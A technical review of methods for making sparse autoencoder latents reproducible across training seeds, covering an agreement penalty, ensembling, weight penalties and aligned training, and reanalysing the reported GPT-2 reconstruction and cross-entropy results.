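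Anders and colleagues also tried a loss term that resembles an agreement penalty. They penalised similarity between latents in the same SAE, hoping to push them off the diagonals. This didn't help, because the term depended on the angles between latents and not on their orientation relative to the data, and the four diagonals are exactly as far apart as the four true directions. The penalty in MFR has the same limitation.

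### Large activations can hide a real direction among many latents

Some real structure doesn't recur across SAEs, because different SAEs can build it from different latents. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten language models in which a few tokens have extremely large activations. As a result, 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers lies along one direction, the first principal component. This direction is well defined, but many sets of latents can reconstruct it.

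Suppose the dominant direction is the first axis of a three-dimensional space, and an SAE has to reconstruct (10, 0, 0). One latent along that axis can do this with an activation of 10. Two latents at 45° to the axis, (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0.71, −0.71, 0), can do it with activations of about 7.1 each, because their second components cancel. Rotating the pair around the axis by any angle gives another exact solution. If an SAE trained from one seed learns this pair and an SAE trained from another seed learns it rotated by 80°, each latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.59 with its nearest counterpart, below the usual cut-off of 0.7. Both SAEs have captured the same real direction, but by this test they share no latents.

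Delisle and Tan call such pieces tiles. In their SAEs, only 0–2.6% of tiles had a counterpart in another run. Only five of the ten dictionaries had latents that closely followed the dominant direction, but these latents, unlike the tiles, recurred in every run.

They also ranked latents by how much the language model's prediction loss rose when they set the latent to zero. In GPT-2, where the SAEs had 3,072 latents, as Marks and colleagues' did, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no counterpart in another run. In the five most affected models, 19–27 of 50 randomly chosen latents would have had no counterpart. Tiles ranked high because removing one breaks the cancellation and leaves the other components behind. In the two Gemma models, where the dominant direction accounts for less of the variance, the most important latents were usually shared.

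To make the SAEs agree, Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to the TopK loss, which makes tiles more expensive than a single aligned latent (14.1 against 10 in the example above). On GPT-2 the results over five seeds were:

| | Without the penalty | With the strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50 latents shared between runs | 6.4% | 94.9% |
| Average number of active latents | 64.00 | 63.47 |
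| Variance outside the dominant direction left unexplained | 13.94% | 13.87% |
| Top 50 latents partly aligned with the dominant direction | 93.6% | 73% |
| All partly aligned latents, per SAE | 65 | 1,307 |
| Partly aligned latents shared between runs | 3% | 72% |

Agreement rose by almost 90 percentage points from near zero while reconstruction barely changed, but this doesn't show that the latents became more correct. The dominant direction was still spread across many latents, including most of the top 50, and the number of latents containing part of it grew twentyfold. Different seeds now mostly divided it in the same way. Some of the partly aligned latents may be real features that happen to point partly in that direction, but nobody can check this without knowing the input features.

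This shows how far agreement can move without a visible effect on reconstruction, although it didn't involve an agreement penalty. In the three-dimensional example, MFR's penalty could rotate two seeds' pairs of tiles around the axis until they matched. The penalty would then be zero, but each SAE would still have two tiles. The penalty might instead improve the latents, because the midpoint between two tiles is closer to the axis than either tile, so averaging could push latents towards the single correct direction. It isn't known which effect would be stronger in a real SAE.

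### What stable and unstable latents do

Gerasimov and colleagues asked more generally whether latents that fail to recur contain real structure. They compared stable latents, which reappear in at least 95% of the other runs, with unstable ones, which reappear in at most 5%. For a latent that reappears in half of the 95 other runs, the standard error of that share is about 5 percentage points. One-to-one matching gave nearly the same set of matched latents, so duplicates don't explain the result.

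They then removed random groups of latents and measured the SAE's reconstruction and the spliced cross-entropy, which is the language model's prediction loss when the SAE's output replaces the original activations. Stable latents were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, so for each stable latent they removed four unstable ones. The unstable group had about 1.6 times as many activations in total, but removing it still did much less damage on both measures. Most of the SAE's contribution to reconstruction and prediction therefore comes from stable latents.

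This seems to contradict Delisle and Tan, who found that the most important latents were the least reproducible. But tiles make up only about 1% of active latents, so a random group of unstable latents would contain few of them. Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive correlation between importance and reproducibility across all latents. The exceptions are concentrated among the most important latents, which researchers often look at first.

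A real but rare feature contributes little to average reconstruction, so a latent with a small effect on the loss isn't necessarily spurious. Whether a latent recurs depends on the SAE as well as the data. When Gerasimov and colleagues widened SAEs on Pythia-160M from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the share of unstable latents fell from 14% to 5% at layer 4 but rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7.

### The same subspace, different latents

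Unstable latents can still span the same subspace across seeds. A subspace is a plane through the origin or its equivalent in more dimensions, and many different sets of directions can span the same one. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents were spread over fewer dimensions than stable ones, and that the main dimensions of one SAE's unstable latents also described another SAE's unstable latents well.

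Effective rank measures the spread of the latents by counting dimensions, with less weight given to those the latents hardly use. For unstable latents it was 59–65% of the 768 dimensions, or about 450–500, compared with about 620 for stable latents. The unstable latents are less spread out, but they still occupy more than half the space. A random subspace of 450 dimensions would contain, on average, 59% of the squared length of an arbitrary vector. The result shows that unstable latents aren't random noise, but it doesn't identify a small set of dimensions in which each run picks its own directions.

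Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether shared subspaces can cause instability by generating data from 100 features in 32 dimensions. Of these, 80 could point in any direction, and the other 20 were confined to one plane. Each input was the sum of eight features, all with strength 1, and the SAEs had *k* = 8. The latents for the 80 free features reappeared in almost every run and matched their features closely. The latents assigned to the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time and matched poorly.

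The generator used all 20 features, so a feature can be in the data without recurring. Their latents spanned fewer dimensions than the other latents did, and the subspaces they spanned were more similar across seeds than expected by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the SAEs recovered the subspace but not the individual features in it.

The recovery was probably not clean, though. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of up to 46°, so if a second SAE had 20 latents scattered at random over the plane, a given direction in the plane would have a match more than 99% of the time. A match rate of only 25% at that cut-off would mean that many of the latents didn't lie in the plane, and perhaps mixed the planar features with others. The synthetic model therefore shows that crowded features become unstable, but not that each seed just chooses different directions within the same plane.

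The data still contained information about the individual features. Gerasimov and colleagues selected inputs on which exactly one unstable latent was active, and added that latent's direction to the reconstruction error. If the SAE has the other features right, the sum is approximately the missing feature. Clustering these sums gave directions that matched the planar features much better than the SAE's own latents did. The procedure relied on knowing the number of planar features. It also isn't a practical training method, because retraining the encoder around the new directions didn't improve reconstruction. But it shows that real features can be detectable in the data without recurring as latents.

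### What an agreement penalty would do to unstable latents

When several sets of latents reconstruct a subspace equally well, an agreement penalty could make all the SAEs in a run learn the same set, but it doesn't favour the set that contains the true features. A second run of MFR, with new seeds for all its SAEs, could produce different latents with equally high agreement. The dictionary would look stable within each run, although the choice of directions was still arbitrary.

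The reconstruction loss is unlikely to prevent this. Removing unstable latents changes the loss only slightly, so it probably does little to constrain them, while the agreement penalty counts every latent equally. The penalty can therefore probably change the latents that vary most between seeds more easily than the others. This would be useful if it moved them towards true features, but we couldn't tell from a small change in reconstruction loss whether it had done that or made an arbitrary choice.

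Discarding latents that fail to recur would also be a mistake if the aim is to list every feature in the data. Paulo and Belrose found that some orphans have clear interpretations, and in the synthetic model, 20 real features appeared only in unstable latents. In the MFR experiment, by contrast, the rarely active latents were similar across SAEs but matched no input feature.

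## What does agreement cost in reconstruction on language-model activations?

Marks and colleagues compared SAEs trained with and without MFR on activations from GPT-2 Small. With MFR, the reconstruction loss was lower for three of the five SAEs and higher for the other two. One would expect an agreement penalty to raise the loss, because it adds a second objective to training.

### The GPT-2 Small experiment

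The activations came from the MLP (the feedforward block) in GPT-2's first layer, which outputs a vector of 768 numbers for each token. Marks and colleagues trained ten SAEs on these vectors, each with 3,072 latents. Five of them trained together with MFR, with *k* = 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30. The other five were baselines, one for each *k*, without MFR. Training used 2 million tokens in batches of 500, which makes 4,000 steps. The final reconstruction losses were:

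| *k* | Baseline | MFR | Change relative to baseline | Change as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.00160 | 0.00132 | −17.5% | −21.21% |
| 12 | 0.00135 | 0.00121 | −10.4% | −11.57% |
| 18 | 0.00122 | 0.00116 | −4.9% | −5.17% |
| 24 | 0.00112 | 0.00114 | +1.8% | +1.75% |
| 30 | 0.00105 | 0.00114 | +8.6% | +7.89% |

The published percentages are each difference divided by the MFR loss instead of the baseline loss, which makes reductions look larger and increases look smaller. The improvement of "up to 21.21%" in the paper's abstract is a 17.5% reduction relative to the baseline, and the average reduction is 4.5%, not 5.66%.

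Each row compares a single MFR SAE with a single baseline, and Marks and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. The five MFR SAEs influenced each other during training, so they count as one run of the method. The 1.8% increase at *k* = 24 could easily be chance. The steady trend from −17.5% to +8.6% looks less like chance, but only more runs with new seeds could show how much of it would recur.

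We also can't judge from the losses how good any of the reconstructions are, because the size of the losses depends on the size of the activations. Gao and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing the error by that of a baseline that always predicts the mean activation. Marks and colleagues don't report such a figure.

A penalty can't lower the best reconstruction loss that an SAE can reach, because any dictionary it can learn with the penalty is also available without it. The reductions at small *k* therefore mean that training left the baselines short of their best loss. With *k* = 6, the baseline could have had a loss at least 17.5% lower. Either 2 million tokens were too few, or the SAE got stuck in a poor local optimum.

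Inactive latents are a likely cause. They tend to be more common when *k* is small, and Gao and colleagues found that having many of them makes reconstruction substantially worse. The agreement penalty can revive some of them. If Marks and colleagues used restarts here, those would also reduce the number of inactive latents. Both would help most where *k* is smallest.

Gao and colleagues keep latents active differently, by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. Only 7% of latents were dead in their largest SAE. Marks and colleagues' baselines had tied weights but no auxiliary loss, so MFR's advantage at small *k* might shrink or disappear against a stronger baseline.

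### How well does GPT-2 predict text from the reconstructions?

Marks and colleagues also measured the spliced cross-entropy, the loss when an SAE's reconstructions replaced the first MLP's outputs, on 10,000 sequences of web text. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the model's probability for the correct token. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of ln 50,257 ≈ 10.82. The intact GPT-2 had a loss of 3.12.

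The last two columns of the following table show these losses rescaled so that uniform guessing is 0% and the intact model is 100%.

| *k* | Baseline | MFR | Change | Baseline on the scale | MFR on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10.798 | 10.121 | −6.3% | 0.3% | 9.1% |
| 12 | 10.300 | 9.782 | −5.0% | 6.8% | 13.5% |
| 18 | 9.742 | 9.367 | −3.8% | 14.1% | 18.9% |
| 24 | 10.505 | 10.136 | −3.5% | 4.2% | 8.9% |
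| 30 | 10.527 | 9.624 | −8.6% | 3.9% | 15.6% |

MFR did better at every *k*, including the two where its reconstruction loss was higher. The percentages in the "Change" column understate the improvement, because no SAE could bring the loss much below 3.12. MFR reduced the increase over the intact model's loss by between 5% and 12%.

But all ten SAEs destroyed most of GPT-2's ability to predict text. A loss of 3.12 is equivalent to guessing uniformly among about 23 tokens. With the best MFR SAE, that number rises to about 11,700, and with the *k* = 6 baseline to about 48,900, nearly the whole vocabulary. Even a predictor based only on token frequencies would beat uniform guessing. The comparison is therefore between models that hardly work, and any advantage may not carry over to SAEs that preserve most of GPT-2's performance.

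Reconstruction loss and cross-entropy also sometimes rank the SAEs differently, which makes small differences hard to interpret. At *k* = 24 and *k* = 30, the SAE with the lower reconstruction loss has the higher cross-entropy. The MFR SAEs at those two values have the same reconstruction loss, 0.00114, but their cross-entropies differ by 0.51, more than the gap of 0.37 between MFR and the baseline at *k* = 24. Raising the baseline's *k* from 18 to 24 lowered the reconstruction loss by 8% but raised the cross-entropy by 0.76. Across all ten SAEs, the correlation between the two measures is only about 0.4.

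One possible reason is that the reconstruction loss weights errors in all directions equally, while GPT-2's predictions depend more on some directions than on others. Differences between seeds could also be responsible, and separating the two explanations would require repeated runs.

### Why a score of 94% can mean almost nothing

These SAEs look much better on a score like the one that Ghosh and colleagues used for reconstruction. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks for SAEs on language models, gives the usual definition:

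$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}.$$

Here $H^*$ is the spliced cross-entropy, $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the loss of the intact model, and $H_0$ is the loss when the activations are set to zero.

For the first MLP of GPT-2 Small, Marks and colleagues measured an $H_0$ of 132.27. This is about twelve times the loss of uniform guessing, which is possible because a model that is confident in wrong tokens can do far worse than one that guesses. With *k* = 6, the scores are

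$$\frac{10.121 - 132.27}{3.12 - 132.27} \approx 94.6\% \ \text{ with MFR}, \qquad \frac{10.798 - 132.27}{3.12 - 132.27} \approx 94.1\% \ \text{ for the baseline}.$$

Marks and colleagues refer to their results as loss recovered. The baseline for this measure leaves GPT-2 predicting no better than chance, and uniform guessing would score 94.0%, so both SAEs appear to recover nearly all of the loss and the difference between them shrinks to half a percentage point. Readers can check this against the raw losses in the paper's table.

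Gao and colleagues warned that setting activations to zero can raise the loss so much that even very poor reconstructions score well by comparison. They replaced GPT-4's activations in the residual stream, the vector that passes from layer to layer, with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million latents. The SAE scored 98.2%, but the resulting loss was that of a language model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute. They prefer the comparison with training compute because it puts the increase in loss on a meaningful scale.

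A real improvement in these measures would not necessarily mean that the features are better. *SAEBench* treats a good balance of sparsity and accuracy as necessary but not sufficient, since small gains don't always lead to better representations or better results on interpretability tasks. The lower cross-entropy suggests that the reconstructions preserved slightly more of what GPT-2 uses. Marks and colleagues also take it as a sign that MFR helps SAEs learn more about the underlying features, which is a broader conclusion than the results support.

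### Why agreement can reduce accuracy

If two SAEs use different directions for good reason, making them agree moves at least one of them away from its best direction. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) calculate how much a similar compromise inside a single SAE worsens reconstruction. They study models such as CLIP, which map images and captions to vectors in a shared space. The same concept can have one direction for images and another for text. In CLIP, the two directions for "baseball" had a cosine of only 0.58.

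An SAE trained on both image and text vectors tends to use separate latents for the same concept in images and in text. Earlier researchers added alignment losses to bring these latents together. One such loss is lower when an image and its caption activate the same latents. Another applies a smaller penalty when the SAE uses one latent for both than when it uses two.

Lee and colleagues consider a single concept with an image direction $\boldsymbol{\phi}$ and a text direction $\boldsymbol{\psi}$, both of length 1, whose cosine $\rho$ is between 0 and 1. While the weight of the alignment loss stays below a critical value, the best SAE keeps both directions and reconstructs perfectly. Above that value, it replaces them with their bisector,

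$$\mathbf{w} = \frac{\boldsymbol{\phi} + \boldsymbol{\psi}}{\|\boldsymbol{\phi} + \boldsymbol{\psi}\|}.$$

Since $\|\boldsymbol{\phi} + \boldsymbol{\psi}\|^2 = 2 + 2\rho$, the squared cosine between the bisector and either original direction is

$$(\mathbf{w} \cdot \boldsymbol{\phi})^2 = \frac{(1+\rho)^2}{2 + 2\rho} = \frac{1+\rho}{2}.$$

The bisector can reconstruct a share $(1+\rho)/2$ of the variance (measured from zero), so it loses $(1-\rho)/2$. The loss is 10% at $\rho = 0.8$ and 25% at $\rho = 0.5$.

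For the loss that rewards shared activity, the critical weight is $2(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$, which is 0.22 at $\rho = 0.8$ and 0.67 at $\rho = 0.5$. Similar directions therefore merge first, and merging them adds the least reconstruction error. The other loss also has a second critical weight, above which the best SAE switches the concept off and loses all of its variance.

The two alignment losses raised reconstruction error by very different amounts. On CLIP vectors for images and captions, an SAE without an alignment loss had a mean squared error of 0.090, averaged over three runs. The loss that rewards shared activity raised this to 0.091, and the other loss raised it to 0.105, an increase of 17%. Lee and colleagues avoided the increase by training separate SAEs for images and text and matching their latents afterwards, which reorders the latents without changing their directions.

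### What this implies for MFR

Those results concern other alignment losses, which act on one SAE's activations for paired inputs, whereas MFR's penalty acts on the weights of several SAEs. If two SAEs both have latents for $\boldsymbol{\phi}$ and $\boldsymbol{\psi}$, they already agree, and the penalty does not worsen reconstruction. It does so only if training for reconstruction alone would give the SAEs different directions, for example because they have different values of *k*.

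Suppose that this is the case for two SAEs, and that one would learn $\boldsymbol{\phi}$ and the other $\boldsymbol{\psi}$, at an angle $\theta$ to each other. Assume also that no other latent is active on the same inputs. The penalty turns each direction by some angle $\delta$ towards the other, and each SAE then fails to reconstruct a share $\sin^2\delta$ of its feature's variance. The two terms of the loss balance when

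$$\tan 2\delta = \frac{r \sin\theta}{1 + r\cos\theta}, \qquad r = \frac{\alpha}{m\,E},$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty, *m* is the number of latents in each SAE, and *E* is the feature's average squared strength over all inputs. If the two directions start with a cosine of 0.8, the result is:

| Relative strength of the penalty, *r* | Cosine between the directions | Variance lost by each SAE |
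|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 2.6% |
| 4 | 0.99 | 6.6% |
| Unlimited | 1 | 10% |

In this simple model, any increase in agreement worsens reconstruction, but the first increases worsen it only slightly. Raising the cosine from 0.80 to 0.95 loses 2.6% of the variance, and raising it from 0.95 to 1 loses another 7.4%. Rare features lose the largest share of their variance because their *E* is small, but this has little effect on the average loss.

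Marks and colleagues don't report how similar the five GPT-2 dictionaries were with and without MFR, so the experiment shows how much reconstruction changed but not how much agreement changed. An 8.6% increase in the loss at *k* = 30 would mean something different if the average cosine had risen from 0.5 to 0.95 than if it had barely moved.

Other methods have increased agreement without visibly worsening reconstruction. Delisle and Tan did this on GPT-2 with both TopK and Gated SAEs. A Gated SAE determines separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. Its usual sparsity penalty acts only on the first step, so they added a penalty on the strengths. The share of the 50 most important latents that recurred across runs rose from 11% to 98%, while the unexplained variance fell from 15.7% to 14.6%. The average number of active latents also rose, from 56.8 to 59.9, which may account for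 some of the improvement. Gerasimov and colleagues also kept almost all of the explained variance when they built SAEs from latents that recur across runs.

Neither method trains SAEs to agree with each other. The results therefore show that SAEs can be made more reproducible without losing reconstruction accuracy, but not that an agreement penalty can do this.

### Does the effect depend on the other SAEs' *k*?

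Marks and colleagues suggest that how MFR affects an SAE's reconstruction loss depends on how that SAE's *k* compares with the *k* of the other SAEs in the run. The GPT-2 results fit this explanation. Among the baselines, the loss falls by 34% between *k* = 6 and *k* = 30. With MFR it falls by only 14%, with no improvement between *k* = 24 and *k* = 30. The penalty seems to have made the SAEs' losses more similar, as one would expect if it pulled the SAEs towards a compromise dictionary.

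A compromise could harm the SAEs with a large *k* more than the others. Gao and colleagues changed *k* after training and found that TopK SAEs had become tuned to the value they were trained with. Reconstruction was still reasonable with fewer latents and slightly better with a few more, but substantially worse with many more. Directions that suit *k* = 6 may therefore work badly at *k* = 30, while directions that suit *k* = 30 may still work fairly well at *k* = 6. This would explain the increases in the loss at large *k* but not the reductions at small *k*, which still require the baselines to have trained poorly.

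Marks and colleagues also trained five MFR SAEs and five baselines, each with 4,096 latents, on 3.5 million vectors from a hospital's collection of EEG recordings. With MFR, the reconstruction loss fell from 0.44 to 0.42 at *k* = 12, from 0.32 to 0.30 at *k* = 24, and from 0.27 to 0.26 at *k* = 36. It stayed at 0.23 at *k* = 48 and rose from 0.20 to 0.21 at *k* = 60. These changes range from a 6% reduction to a 5% increase, but because the losses are given to only two decimals, the true reduction at *k* = 36 could be from 0 to 7%. Marks and colleagues think the gains were smaller than on GPT-2 because there is less evidence of superposition in EEG data. As on GPT-2, the three SAEs with the smallest *k* improved and the one with the largest got worse. The SAE with *k* = 24 had the second-smallest *k* here and improved, while on GPT-2 it had the second-largest and got slightly worse. This favours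 *k* relative to the other SAEs, rather than absolute *k*, as the explanation, although the data and the number of latents also differed.

A direct test would be to train the *k* = 30 SAE on GPT-2 alongside others with a larger *k*. If that SAE's loss then fell below the baseline, relative *k* would be the better explanation. Marks and colleagues didn't try this. They also didn't train a group of five SAEs with the same *k*, which would have shown the penalty's effect without differences in sparsity.

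Other research suggests that SAEs with different *k* can share directions without losing much accuracy. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, trained a single SAE to reconstruct well at every *k* up to 128. For each input, they rank the latents by activation and compute the reconstruction from the first one, the first two, and so on. The loss is the average error over all of these reconstructions:

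$$L = \frac{1}{128} \sum_{j=1}^{128} \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_j\|^2 ,$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j$ uses only the *j* most active latents. On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents, this SAE matched or outperformed separate TopK SAEs with *k* = 32, 64 and 128. Its latents were also about as easy to explain at *k* = 128 as at *k* = 32, whereas ordinary TopK SAEs tended to become harder to explain as *k* grew.

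Gao and colleagues tried a simpler version, which sums the TopK losses for two values of *k*. This kept the SAE from tuning itself to a single *k*, but reconstruction at the original *k* was slightly worse than with ordinary training. Sharing a dictionary therefore seems to worsen reconstruction only slightly or not at all, at least for the values of *k* in these studies.

Balagansky and colleagues train the same directions on the reconstruction loss for every *k*, so training can favor directions that work for all of them. The penalty in MFR pulls directions together whether or not this helps reconstruction. Balagansky and colleagues also trained on a billion tokens, 500 times as many as Marks and colleagues. The higher losses at *k* = 24 and *k* = 30 may therefore be due to the strength of the penalty or the short training, and not to different values of *k* requiring conflicting dictionaries.

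## How do other uses of several runs, and other ways to stabilise one, compare?

MFR is designed to remove differences between SAEs, whereas Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, make use of them. Each run finds only some of the available features, so they train several SAEs from different seeds and combine the results. Other researchers have tried to make a single SAE learn the same latents whatever its seed, which avoids having to train several.

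### Combining SAEs without making them agree

Gadgil and colleagues combine SAEs in two ways. Naive bagging trains *J* SAEs independently from different initial weights and averages their reconstructions. It is "naive" because every SAE trains on the same data, whereas ordinary bagging gives each model a different random sample. Boosting trains the SAEs one after another. The first learns to reconstruct the activations, and each later SAE learns to reconstruct the error that remains. The output is the sum of the reconstructions.

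In both cases, the result has the same form as the output of one wide SAE. If SAE *j* has decoder $\mathbf{W}'^{(j)}$, activations $\mathbf{z}^{(j)}$ and decoder bias $\mathbf{b}^{(j)}$, a weighted sum of the outputs is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{J} \beta_j \left(\mathbf{W}'^{(j)}\mathbf{z}^{(j)} + \mathbf{b}^{(j)}\right) = \left[\mathbf{W}'^{(1)} \cdots \mathbf{W}'^{(J)}\right] \begin{bmatrix} \beta_1 \mathbf{z}^{(1)} \\ \vdots \\ \beta_J \mathbf{z}^{(J)} \end{bmatrix} + \sum_{j=1}^{J} \beta_j \mathbf{b}^{(j)} ,$$

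with $\beta_j = 1/J$ for bagging and 1 for boosting. The matrix on the right holds the decoder directions of all the SAEs side by side. Ensembling therefore concatenates the dictionaries. It doesn't change or remove any latent, and if two SAEs have learned the same feature, the ensemble has two copies of it.

Ensembles have a different use from MFR. In the two versions of MMCS from earlier, *F* is the set of input features and *A* is the dictionary. Adding directions to *A* cannot lower MMCS(*F*, *A*), and it raises the score when an ensemble finds features that a single run missed. But the ensemble's MMCS(*A*, *F*) is the average of the individual SAEs' scores. If a quarter of the latents in each SAE are spurious, a quarter of the ensemble's latents are too.

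Bagging also needs the variety that MFR removes, because the average of eight identical reconstructions is the same reconstruction. Gadgil and colleagues show this with a standard decomposition of the expected squared error. One part, *B*, is the error of the average output over all possible seeds. The other, *V*, is the variation between seeds. A single SAE has an expected error of *B* + *V*, and an average of *J* independent SAEs has

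$$B + \frac{V}{J}.$$

Their measured errors for one SAE and for eight are enough to solve for both parts. *V* is about 18% of a single SAE's error on GELU-1L (a language model with one layer), 29% on Pythia-160M and 77% on Gemma-2-2B. On the two smaller models, most of the error is therefore common to all seeds, and averaging more runs would not remove that part. These are errors in reconstruction, not in directions, but they show how much independent runs can have in common.

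### What the ensembles gained

Gadgil and colleagues trained SAEs with about 16,000 latents each on 800 million tokens. They used ReLU SAEs for GELU-1L, TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M, and JumpReLU SAEs, which learn an activation threshold for each latent, for Gemma-2-2B. They chose settings so that a single SAE explained about 90% of the variance. Each ensemble had eight SAEs, and the main baseline was one SAE with as many latents as the whole ensemble.

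They measured stability by repeating everything five times. For each latent in one repetition, they took the highest cosine similarity with any latent in the other four, then averaged these values over latents.

| | One SAE | One wider SAE | Bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, GELU-1L | 87.5% | 94.6% | 89.5% | 96.1% |
| Variance explained, Pythia-160M | 90.6% | 98.7% | 92.9% | 99.8% |
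| Variance explained, Gemma-2-2B | 92.0% | 94.8% | 97.4% | 99.5% |
| Stability, GELU-1L | 0.705 | 0.372 | 0.745 | 0.707 |
| Stability, Pythia-160M | 0.677 | 0.204 | 0.731 | 0.680 |
| Stability, Gemma-2-2B | 0.581 | 0.268 | 0.633 | 0.583 |

Boosting reconstructed best on all three models. The gains in stability are less convincing, because a latent from a single SAE can be matched in only four other dictionaries, while a latent from an ensemble of eight can be matched in 32. Bagging doesn't change the directions of the latents, so its higher score must come from the larger number of dictionaries. Boosting has the same advantage but is only as stable as a single SAE, which suggests that the latents of its later SAEs are less reproducible than those of the first.

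The wider SAE is also a weak baseline for stability. On Pythia-160M it scored 0.204, while random directions would score about 0.17, so many of its latents may never have moved far from their starting points. It was trained on only one pass over the data, despite having eight times as many latents. Training took 29 hours on one GPU, compared with 46 hours for the bagged ensemble and 48 for the boosted one.

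Gadgil and colleagues then tried the ensembles on two practical tasks. In concept detection, they picked the latent that best separated texts with and without some property, such as a positive review or a particular programming language, and trained a classifier on it. In spurious-correlation removal, they started with a classifier that had learned to tell, for example, professors from nurses using biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses women. They removed the 20 latents most closely related to gender and measured how much of the gap to an unbiased classifier this closed. The following figures are averages over four datasets or four pairs of professions, for SAEs on Pythia-70M:

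| | One SAE | One wider SAE | Bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept detection, best latent | 75.0% | 74.3% | 75.8% | 74.6% |
| Concept detection, best five latents | 83.5% | 83.4% | 78.8% | 83.9% |
| Share of the bias gap closed | 2.2% | 2.8% | 1.1% | 3.8% |

With one latent, the differences are within the margin of error on most of the datasets. With five, bagging falls behind, probably because the five best latents may include duplicates. Duplicates would also explain bagging's low score on bias removal, because deleting 20 latents leaves other duplicates of the gender features. On Pythia-160M, though, bagging closed 65% of the gap and a single SAE only 49%, so duplicates don't always do harm. A related test measures how precisely one can disrupt a chosen concept by removing latents. On the same model, bagging scored 0.016 on this test and a single SAE scored 0.264.

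### Why better reconstruction doesn't show that the features are real

An extra latent can reduce the reconstruction error without matching any feature. Suppose the input features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the first SAE in a boosted ensemble reconstructs the input (3, 4) as (3, 0). The remaining error is (0, 4), with a squared length of 16. If the second SAE has a single latent along the diagonal, (0.71, 0.71), it outputs (2, 2). That leaves an error of (−2, 2), with a squared length of 8, half of what it was before.

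An ensemble can reconstruct activations more easily than a single SAE because it has many more active latents. On Pythia-160M each SAE keeps 128 latents active, so an ensemble of eight has up to 1,024, in a space of only 768 dimensions. Any set of directions that spans the space can express any vector in it, so the ensemble's explained variance of 99.8% is no evidence that the SAEs found the directions that generated the data. The wider SAE is a fairer comparison because Gadgil and colleagues tuned it to be about as active as the boosted ensemble, though they couldn't make it as active as the bagged one.

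One defence of ensembles is that the total number of active latents matters little if each latent is interpretable. Explanations written by a language model scored about as well for ensembles as for single SAEs (0.857 for bagging, 0.852 for boosting and 0.840 for a single SAE on Pythia-160M). This is expected for bagging, because its latents come from ordinary SAEs. But someone trying to explain why the model responded to a token would still have eight times as many latents to read, many of them copies.

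One could also start with independently trained SAEs, as in bagging, and keep only the latents that recur across them, as Gerasimov and colleagues did. Unlike MFR, this keeps the runs independent.

### Penalising large weights

The simplest way to stabilise a single SAE is to add a penalty on the squared size of its weights. Jedryszek and Crook add

$$\lambda \left(\|\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\|^2 + \|\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\|^2\right)$$

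to the reconstruction loss. They reason that sparsity alone doesn't determine a unique solution, and that a preference for small weights might narrow the choice. In their language-model SAEs every decoder direction has length 1, so only the encoder can shrink.

Fewer than 2% of latents were shared across seeds without the penalty, compared with about 35% of surviving latents with it. The average cosine between a latent and its nearest counterpart rose from at most 0.32 to about 0.7.

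But about 90% of the latents ended up at zero, leaving only 1,699 of 16,384 with *k* = 40. The penalty shrinks all encoder weights a little at every step, and only active latents get a gradient from the reconstruction loss to counteract this. A rarely active latent therefore shrinks, ranks among the *k* largest even less often, and ends up at zero. The number of shared latents rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600, a much smaller change than in the percentages. On images of handwritten digits, the number rose proportionally more, from about 27 to 197 out of 1,568 latents.

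Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a suitable dictionary size, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents might do as well. Paulo and Belrose found that narrower SAEs overlap more, which supports this. Training such an SAE would settle the question, but Jedryszek and Crook leave that to future work.

They also tested steering, which means adding a latent's decoder direction to the activations while the model writes, and checking whether the text moves towards the concept in the latent's explanation. The success rate rose from 6.3% without the penalty to 13.0% with it. However, these rates count only latents with a valid explanation. All 300 latents sampled without the penalty had one, but only 185 of the 300 sampled with it did. Counting the unexplained latents as failures lowers the rate with the penalty to 8.0%.

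For reconstruction on language models, they report that SAEs with the penalty often have one of the best trade-offs across several benchmark scores. They show this in plots and don't give a number for the change in reconstruction alone.

### Linking each latent's two directions

*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) constrains how each latent's encoder direction relates to its decoder direction, rather than shrinking the weights. The paper's alignment score is the inner product of the two directions. In existing SAEs, the scores cluster near 1 and near 0. If a latent with decoder direction $\mathbf{d}$ has a score of 1, its encoder (ignoring biases) maps the input $s\,\mathbf{d}$ to *s*, so the latent reconstructs that input by itself.

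For SAEs on a small Pythia model, a latent's alignment score had a correlation of 0.65 with its similarity to its nearest counterpart in a larger SAE. Without training a second SAE, one can therefore get a rough idea of which latents will recur.

Aligned training fixes the score at 1 for every latent. It lets a vector $\mathbf{a}$ vary freely and computes the encoder direction as

$$\mathbf{w} = \mathbf{a} + \frac{1 - \mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\|\mathbf{d}\|^2}\,\mathbf{d}.$$

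For example, with $\mathbf{d} = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $\mathbf{a} = (1, 0)$, the inner product is 0.6. The formula adds 0.4 times $\mathbf{d}$, which gives $\mathbf{w} = (1.24, 0.32)$ and $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d} = 1$. The encoder direction can still differ from the decoder direction, for instance to avoid responding to a similar feature. The method requires training only one SAE and has no penalty to tune.

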